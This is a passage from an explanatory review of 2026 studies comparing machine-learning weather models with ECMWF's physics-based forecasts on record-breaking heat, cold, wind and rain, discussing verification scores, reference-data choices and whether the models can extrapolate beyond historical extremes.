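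One safeguard is to test against data that no model used in training. Yuval and colleagues did this with a second dataset, the Global Precipitation Climatology Project, and NeuralGCM still beat the ECMWF ensemble for daily rain. But that dataset also combines satellite estimates with gauges, so it may share some of IMERG's errors. Loveday and Hertneky tested against gauges, which are more independent but are scarce over much of the tropics and absent from most of the ocean.

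Another safeguard is to correct every model towards the same observations before comparing them. In East Africa, most of the differences in CRPS disappeared after this step. Correcting AIFS-CRPS and IFS similarly would show how much of Laxmi's lead comes from better weather forecasts and how much from having learned what rain looks like in IMERG.

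## Why studies of record-breaking weather disagree

In 2026, researchers disagreed about whether machine-learning models can forecast weather more extreme than anything on record. In April, Zhang, Fischer and colleagues found that HRES, ECMWF's single high-resolution physics-based forecast, predicted record heat, cold and wind better than leading machine-learning models did (*Physics-based models outperform AI weather forecasts of record-breaking extremes*). In June, Biegert and colleagues found that machine-learning forecasts generally contained more information about records, including rain records.

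Two studies followed in October. In *Probabilistic AI models outperform numerical weather prediction models on record breaking heat*, Jakob Wessel and colleagues compared ensembles instead of single forecasts. Van Velthoven, Decancq and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the record*, also tested ensembles and re-ran a version of the April comparison. Only one of the four studies covers rain:

| Study | Weather | Forecasts | Main test |
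|---|---|---|---|
| Zhang and colleagues | Heat, cold, wind | Single | RMSE on cases where a record occurred |
| Biegert and colleagues | Rain, heat, cold, wind, air pressure | Single, statistically corrected | twCRPS on all cases |
| Wessel and colleagues | Heat | Ensembles | Brier score and twCRPS on all cases |
| Van Velthoven and colleagues | Heat, cold, wind | Ensembles and single | Brier score and twCRPS on all cases; RMSE on records |

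### What counts as a record

Zhang and colleagues found the highest and lowest values in the ERA5 reanalysis from 1979 to 2017 for each grid cell and calendar month. Any value above the highest in the test year counted as a heat or wind record, and any temperature below the lowest counted as a cold record. This gave 162,751 heat records, 32,991 cold records and 53,345 wind records over land in 2020. They did not update the thresholds after a new record, because the models had finished training and couldn't learn from it. A single heatwave can therefore produce many records, at neighbouring cells and on successive days.

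Monthly records are common even in a stable climate, where each month has a 1 in 42 chance of beating the previous 41 years. At that rate, about a quarter of places would set at least one monthly record in a year. Biegert and colleagues compared 2020 with data from 1979 to 2019 and found rain records at 27% of grid points and heat records at 34%. A rain record for a dry month can also be too small to cause any damage.

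Because a record threshold is a single extreme value, small differences between datasets change which cases exceed it. For 2022, Wessel and colleagues counted 622,799 heat records in ERA5 and 795,818 in the HRES analysis, which is ECMWF's estimate of the weather at the start of each HRES forecast. The two datasets shared 317,268 of these records.

### The case for the physics-based model

Zhang and colleagues compared HRES with GraphCast, Pangu-Weather and FuXi, three machine-learning models that issue single forecasts. Over all cases in 2020, the machine-learning models mostly had lower RMSE for temperature and wind. For record-breaking cases alone, HRES had lower RMSE at almost all lead times, and its advantage was largest at short lead times. The result was the same in 2018, for which FuXi forecasts were not available.

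The machine-learning models also forecast too few records and underestimated their intensity. Their errors grew almost in proportion to the margin by which the weather exceeded the old record, as if the forecasts had a soft upper limit. Zhang and colleagues attribute this to extrapolation. Neural networks learn from past weather and can behave unpredictably outside its range, whereas the equations in a physics-based model stay the same when the weather passes a historical record.

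Choosing cases by their outcome creates the forecaster's dilemma, and Zhang and colleagues say the RMSE on records should not be the only criterion. They also varied the warning threshold and measured both the share of records detected and the share of warnings that were correct, which accounts for false alarms. HRES was again better. When they kept only the cases where both HRES and a version of GraphCast forecast a record, HRES still had smaller errors.

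Because the main comparison evaluated HRES against the HRES analysis and the other models against ERA5, the study repeated it with the HRES analysis as the truth for every model, using operational versions of GraphCast and Pangu-Weather. HRES remained ahead, even though GraphCast's developers had fine-tuned the operational version on HRES analyses from 2016 to 2021, which include the test year.

### Forecasting the mean or one possible outcome

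GraphCast and similar models learn by minimising squared error, so their forecasts approximate the mean of the possible outcomes, which for rain is the expected amount. HRES calculates one physically possible outcome, which can include storms at full strength.

Suppose a town floods on one day in ten, when 105 mm of rain falls, and gets 5 mm on every other day. A physics-based run forecasts 105 mm on one day in ten, and half of those flood forecasts are right. A second forecaster sees only this run and forecasts the mean rainfall given what the run shows. When the run forecasts a flood, that mean is 55 mm. When it does not, a flood still follows 5.6% of the time, so the mean is 10.6 mm.

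| | Physics-based run | Mean forecast |
|---|---|---|
| RMSE, all days | 31.6 mm | 26.9 mm |
| RMSE, flood days | 70.7 mm | 75.6 mm |
| Average forecast on flood days | 55 mm | 32.8 mm |
| Days with a forecast above 100 mm | 10% | 0% |

The mean forecast is better over all days but worse on flood days, as in Zhang and colleagues' results. Yet both forecasters have the same information and rank the days in the same order, so their potential CRPS and potential twCRPS are identical.

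The run's advantage on flood days depends on its skill. If it predicted floods on random days, its RMSE on real flood days would be 94.9 mm, compared with 90 mm for a constant forecast of the 15 mm mean. This may help explain why HRES's advantage was largest at short lead times, when a single run is most likely to predict an extreme in the right place.

The same reasoning can produce errors that grow with the size of the record. Measure the outcome and the run as departures from normal, each scaled to have a variance of 1, and let r be their correlation. If both follow a normal distribution and the outcome is y, the run averages ry. The best mean forecast based on that run is r times the run, so it averages r²y. The average shortfalls are

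(1 − r)y for the run and (1 − r²)y for the mean forecast.

With r = 0.9, these are 0.10y and 0.19y. Both grow linearly with y, although neither forecast has an upper limit. Van Velthoven and colleagues prove more generally that, for a given forecast situation, even an ideal mean forecast is too low on average once the evaluator keeps only outcomes above a threshold, and that raising the threshold can't reduce the shortfall.

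However, this doesn't explain everything Zhang and colleagues found. The ratio of the two shortfalls is 1 + r, so the mean forecast's shortfall can grow at most twice as fast as the run's. For cold records, though, HRES's error hardly grew, while the machine-learning models' errors rose almost linearly. Part of that difference could come from judging the models against different data or from the small number of very deep cold records, but a real problem with extrapolation could also contribute.

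### How the reference data changed the result

Van Velthoven and colleagues repeated the comparison for 2020 on a coarser 1.5° grid. They varied the dataset used to identify records separately from the one used to measure errors. The RMSEs two days ahead, in °C for heat and m/s for wind, were:

| Records identified in | Errors measured against | HRES, heat | GraphCast, heat | HRES, wind | GraphCast, wind |
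|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ERA5 | ERA5 | 2.27 | 1.42 | 1.35 | 1.59 |
| ERA5 | HRES analysis | 0.87 | 1.40 | 1.16 | 1.51 |
| HRES analysis | HRES analysis | 1.16 | 1.80 | 1.01 | 1.52 |

For heat, each model did better when scored against the data it started from. The ranking reversal also appeared over all cases, so it was not specific to records. Zhang and colleagues' main design corresponds to comparing GraphCast's 1.42 in the first row with HRES's 1.16 in the last, which puts HRES ahead.

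The models' ranking also reversed for warnings of heat records. Against ERA5, GraphCast detected 34% of the records and 74% of its warnings were correct, compared with 25% and 35% for HRES. Against the HRES analysis, HRES detected 68% of the records and 44% of its warnings were correct, compared with 40% and 40% for GraphCast.

HRES's advantage was more robust for wind records, where it had the lowest RMSE in every combination of datasets. But this test still selected cases by outcome. In cases where both models had forecast a wind record, GraphCast had the lower error when measured against ERA5 (0.90 vs. 1.11 m/s), and the two were almost equal when measured against the HRES analysis.

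### The evidence on record rain

Zhang and colleagues left out rain because ERA5's rain data have large regional biases and depend strongly on resolution. Biegert and colleagues included rain and used ERA5 as the truth. They compared 24-hour totals for 2020 from GraphCast, FuXi and HRES on a 1.5° grid, but not from Pangu-Weather, which does not forecast rain.

They converted each single-valued forecast into a distribution with EasyUQ and scored it with the twCRPS. For monthly records, they first subtracted the local record from both the forecast and the observation, so that any value above zero was a record. They included all cases in the score, even those without a record.

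The data contained 14,417 monthly rain records among about 20 million pairs of forecasts and observations, or roughly one in 1,400. Many of these records are not independent. One storm can produce records at several neighbouring grid points, and it can count twice at the same point because the 24-hour totals were 12 hours apart and overlapped.

GraphCast had the best score for monthly rain records at every lead time from one to ten days. Its advantage over HRES was large at short lead times and smaller at longer ones. The models' ranking barely changed as Biegert and colleagues raised the threshold from the lowest historical amounts to the highest. GraphCast and FuXi were about equal for the 99th percentile and the all-time record.

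At individual grid points, the evidence was much weaker. In about 97% of cases for the 99th percentile, across all variables and lead times, no model was significantly better than all the others. The clearest exceptions included one-day-ahead rain forecasts in the tropics, where GraphCast was significantly better than the other models at many points.

One reason for caution about GraphCast's lead on rain is that it learned from ERA5 rain, and no second rain dataset was available as a check. Biegert and colleagues repeated their comparison against the HRES analysis for other variables, but that dataset contains no 24-hour rain totals. EasyUQ can correct amounts that are consistently too high or low at a grid point, but it can't remove GraphCast's advantage of having learned where and when ERA5 tends to produce rain.

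Second, GraphCast's forecasts started from ERA5, which uses observations from up to nine hours after the starting time, while the HRES analysis uses observations from up to only three hours after. The extra six hours of observations would help most at short lead times, where GraphCast's advantage was largest.

Third, a 1.5° grid cell is about 170 km across at the equator, too wide to show the local downpours that cause flash floods.

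### Several scores for the same forecasts

A parallel study by Biegert, Allen, Zhang and Lerch, which Biegert and colleagues summarise, removed some of these differences. It compared HRES with operational versions of Pangu-Weather, GraphCast and Aurora, another machine-learning model, on heat, cold and wind records in 2022. All four models started from the same analysis fields, which also served as the truth. The ranking still depended on the score:

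- On cases where a record occurred, HRES was ahead.
- On the potential twCRPS, HRES was best at short lead times but no longer consistently ahead at longer ones.
- On the threshold-weighted squared error, which rewards forecasting the mean, HRES was worst at longer lead times.

The machine-learning models forecast records less often than HRES, so their errors above the threshold came mainly from misses, while HRES's came mainly from false alarms. The team traced the differences in ranking mostly to calibration and less to the ability to tell when a record was likely. This supports the explanation based on means and single runs, but HRES still did better at short lead times after the statistical correction.

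That lead also qualifies the earlier check against the HRES analysis, in which GraphCast generally beat HRES on records in 2020. GraphCast's developers had fine-tuned that version on data that included 2020 but not 2022.

### Ensembles and record heat

Comparing ensembles avoids the mismatch between a mean and a single run, because both systems forecast a distribution. Wessel and colleagues tested WeatherNext 2 (64 members) and WeatherGen, an operational version of GenCast (56 members), against the IFS ensemble (50 members), and also included a version of the IFS ensemble with a simple statistical correction. The forecasts covered land temperatures in 2022, up to five days ahead, on a 0.25° grid, with the HRES analysis used as the truth.

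| | WeatherNext 2 | WeatherGen | Corrected IFS | IFS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brier score for records, improvement over IFS (three days ahead) | 24% | 21% | 14% | 0 |
| Observed records divided by forecast records (three days ahead) | 0.97 | about 0.95 | 0.72 | 1.48 |
| Records above every member (12 hours to five days ahead) | 9–17% | 11–21% | 9–16% | 39–45% |

The twCRPS gave a similar ranking. Both machine-learning ensembles also did well on the severity check of tail calibration, which tests the amounts above a high threshold.

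The last row of the table is hard to interpret because it includes only cases where a record occurred. In a calibrated 50-member ensemble, about 2% of all observations would exceed every member, but the share is naturally higher among records. Over-forecasting lowers this share. The corrected IFS has the lowest range, but it forecast records about 39% too often and had a worse Brier score than either machine-learning ensemble.

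Wessel and colleagues also found that HRES had a much lower RMSE on records than the IFS ensemble mean, which they attribute to comparing a single run with a mean. But HRES was above the ensemble mean in more than 80% of record cases, while a run that differed from the mean at random would be above it only about half the time. HRES also had a finer grid than the ensemble in 2022 and was scored against its own analysis, and both could have lowered its error.

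The results again depended on the reference data. Against ERA5, the machine-learning ensembles lost much of their advantage, and the IFS ensemble had the better Brier score for records three days ahead. Wessel and colleagues therefore also scored the forecasts against observations from 5,778 weather stations. WeatherNext 2 improved the Brier score for station records by 10% three days ahead and 19% half a day later, and WeatherGen improved it by 7% and 16%. The stations provide a more independent check, although both analyses use their data.

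Van Velthoven and colleagues found that WeatherNext 2 beat the IFS ensemble on heat records even when the forecasts were scored against ERA5. Their results may differ from those of Wessel and colleagues partly because the two studies defined records differently. Wessel and colleagues set separate records for each hour, so a warm night could count, and the IFS ensemble's advantage against ERA5 appeared at an hour when it is night over most land. Van Velthoven and colleagues used one monthly record for both hours they tested, so in most places only the warmer hour is likely to break it.

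### What remains of the concern about extrapolation

In conference slides from May 2026, Zhang and colleagues limited their conclusion to models that issue single forecasts and said they were still evaluating probabilistic ones. In their April paper, they had expected machine-learning ensembles to face similar problems because they are trained on the same historical data. In the October results, the machine-learning ensembles did no worse than the physics-based one for heat, even if they had such problems.

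The evidence is thinner for temperatures far above the old record. Van Velthoven and colleagues measured this distance in units of the local monthly maximum's year-to-year standard deviation. In two-day forecasts, four machine-learning ensembles improved on the IFS ensemble's twCRPS by 18–34% with the threshold at the record and by 55–62% with it two standard deviations higher. But only 28 cases exceeded the higher threshold, and some may have come from the same heatwave.

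Much of the improvement also came from cases where no record occurred. The IFS ensemble predicted heat above the higher threshold about eight times as often as it occurred in ERA5, so the other ensembles could beat it by raising fewer false alarms. Three of the four had larger errors than the IFS ensemble on the cases that exceeded the threshold. Avoiding false alarms is useful, but it doesn't show that a model can predict unprecedented heat.

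The results for wind were more mixed. WeatherNext 2 and another ensemble, U-Cast, had a twCRPS about 5% worse than the IFS ensemble's at a lead time of ten days and a threshold two standard deviations above the record. A third, ArchesWeatherGen, was better than the IFS ensemble at every threshold and lead time tested.

Biegert and colleagues' scores can't rule out an upper limit on a model's forecast values, because the statistical correction takes its amounts from the observations. A model that forecasts 60 mm before 90 mm falls and 70 mm before 150 mm falls can have a perfect potential twCRPS even if it never forecasts more than 70 mm.

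A local record is also an imperfect test of extrapolation, because a global model may have learned from similar weather elsewhere. Zhang and colleagues cite earlier research in which GraphCast predicted the unprecedented 2024 rainfall in Dubai well, possibly because the rainfall resembled past extremes in other regions. A more direct test would be to retrain the model without certain extremes in its training data and check whether it could still forecast them.

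### Why heat results need not apply to rain

Temperature varies smoothly across space, so a forecast that misplaces a heatwave by 50 km can still be nearly right at most locations. The same error in a rain forecast can mean predicting a dry day where record rain falls. Averaging over possible storm positions therefore lowers peak rainfall more than it lowers heatwave temperatures, and the mean forecast may stay far below the record even when the model output shows a serious risk.

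Rain records can also be broken by wider margins than temperature records. If temperature is normally distributed with a standard deviation of 3°C and the record is 3.5 standard deviations above average, days that break the record do so by about 0.8°C on average. If rain follows the heavy-tailed distribution used earlier, in which the chance of more than z mm is (1 + z/10)⁻², and the record is 100 mm, days that break it do so by 110 mm on average. A model could therefore extrapolate well enough for heat but poorly for rain.

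The best evidence for heat came from thousands of stations, but rain gauges are harder to use because they can miss the centre of a storm. Wessel and colleagues also warn that there may be too few cases of extreme rain for a statistical test. They leave open whether machine-learning models can forecast extreme rain beyond the historical record.

None of the four studies compared machine-learning ensembles with physics-based ones on record rain. Biegert and colleagues scored both GenCast and the IFS ensemble on record rain, but only to check whether the potential twCRPS of a single forecast is a good guide to the twCRPS of a related ensemble. One reason for concern about machine-learning ensembles is that Laxmi, which was trained on satellite rain, forecast no daily totals above 300 mm, whereas the IFS ensemble forecast some.
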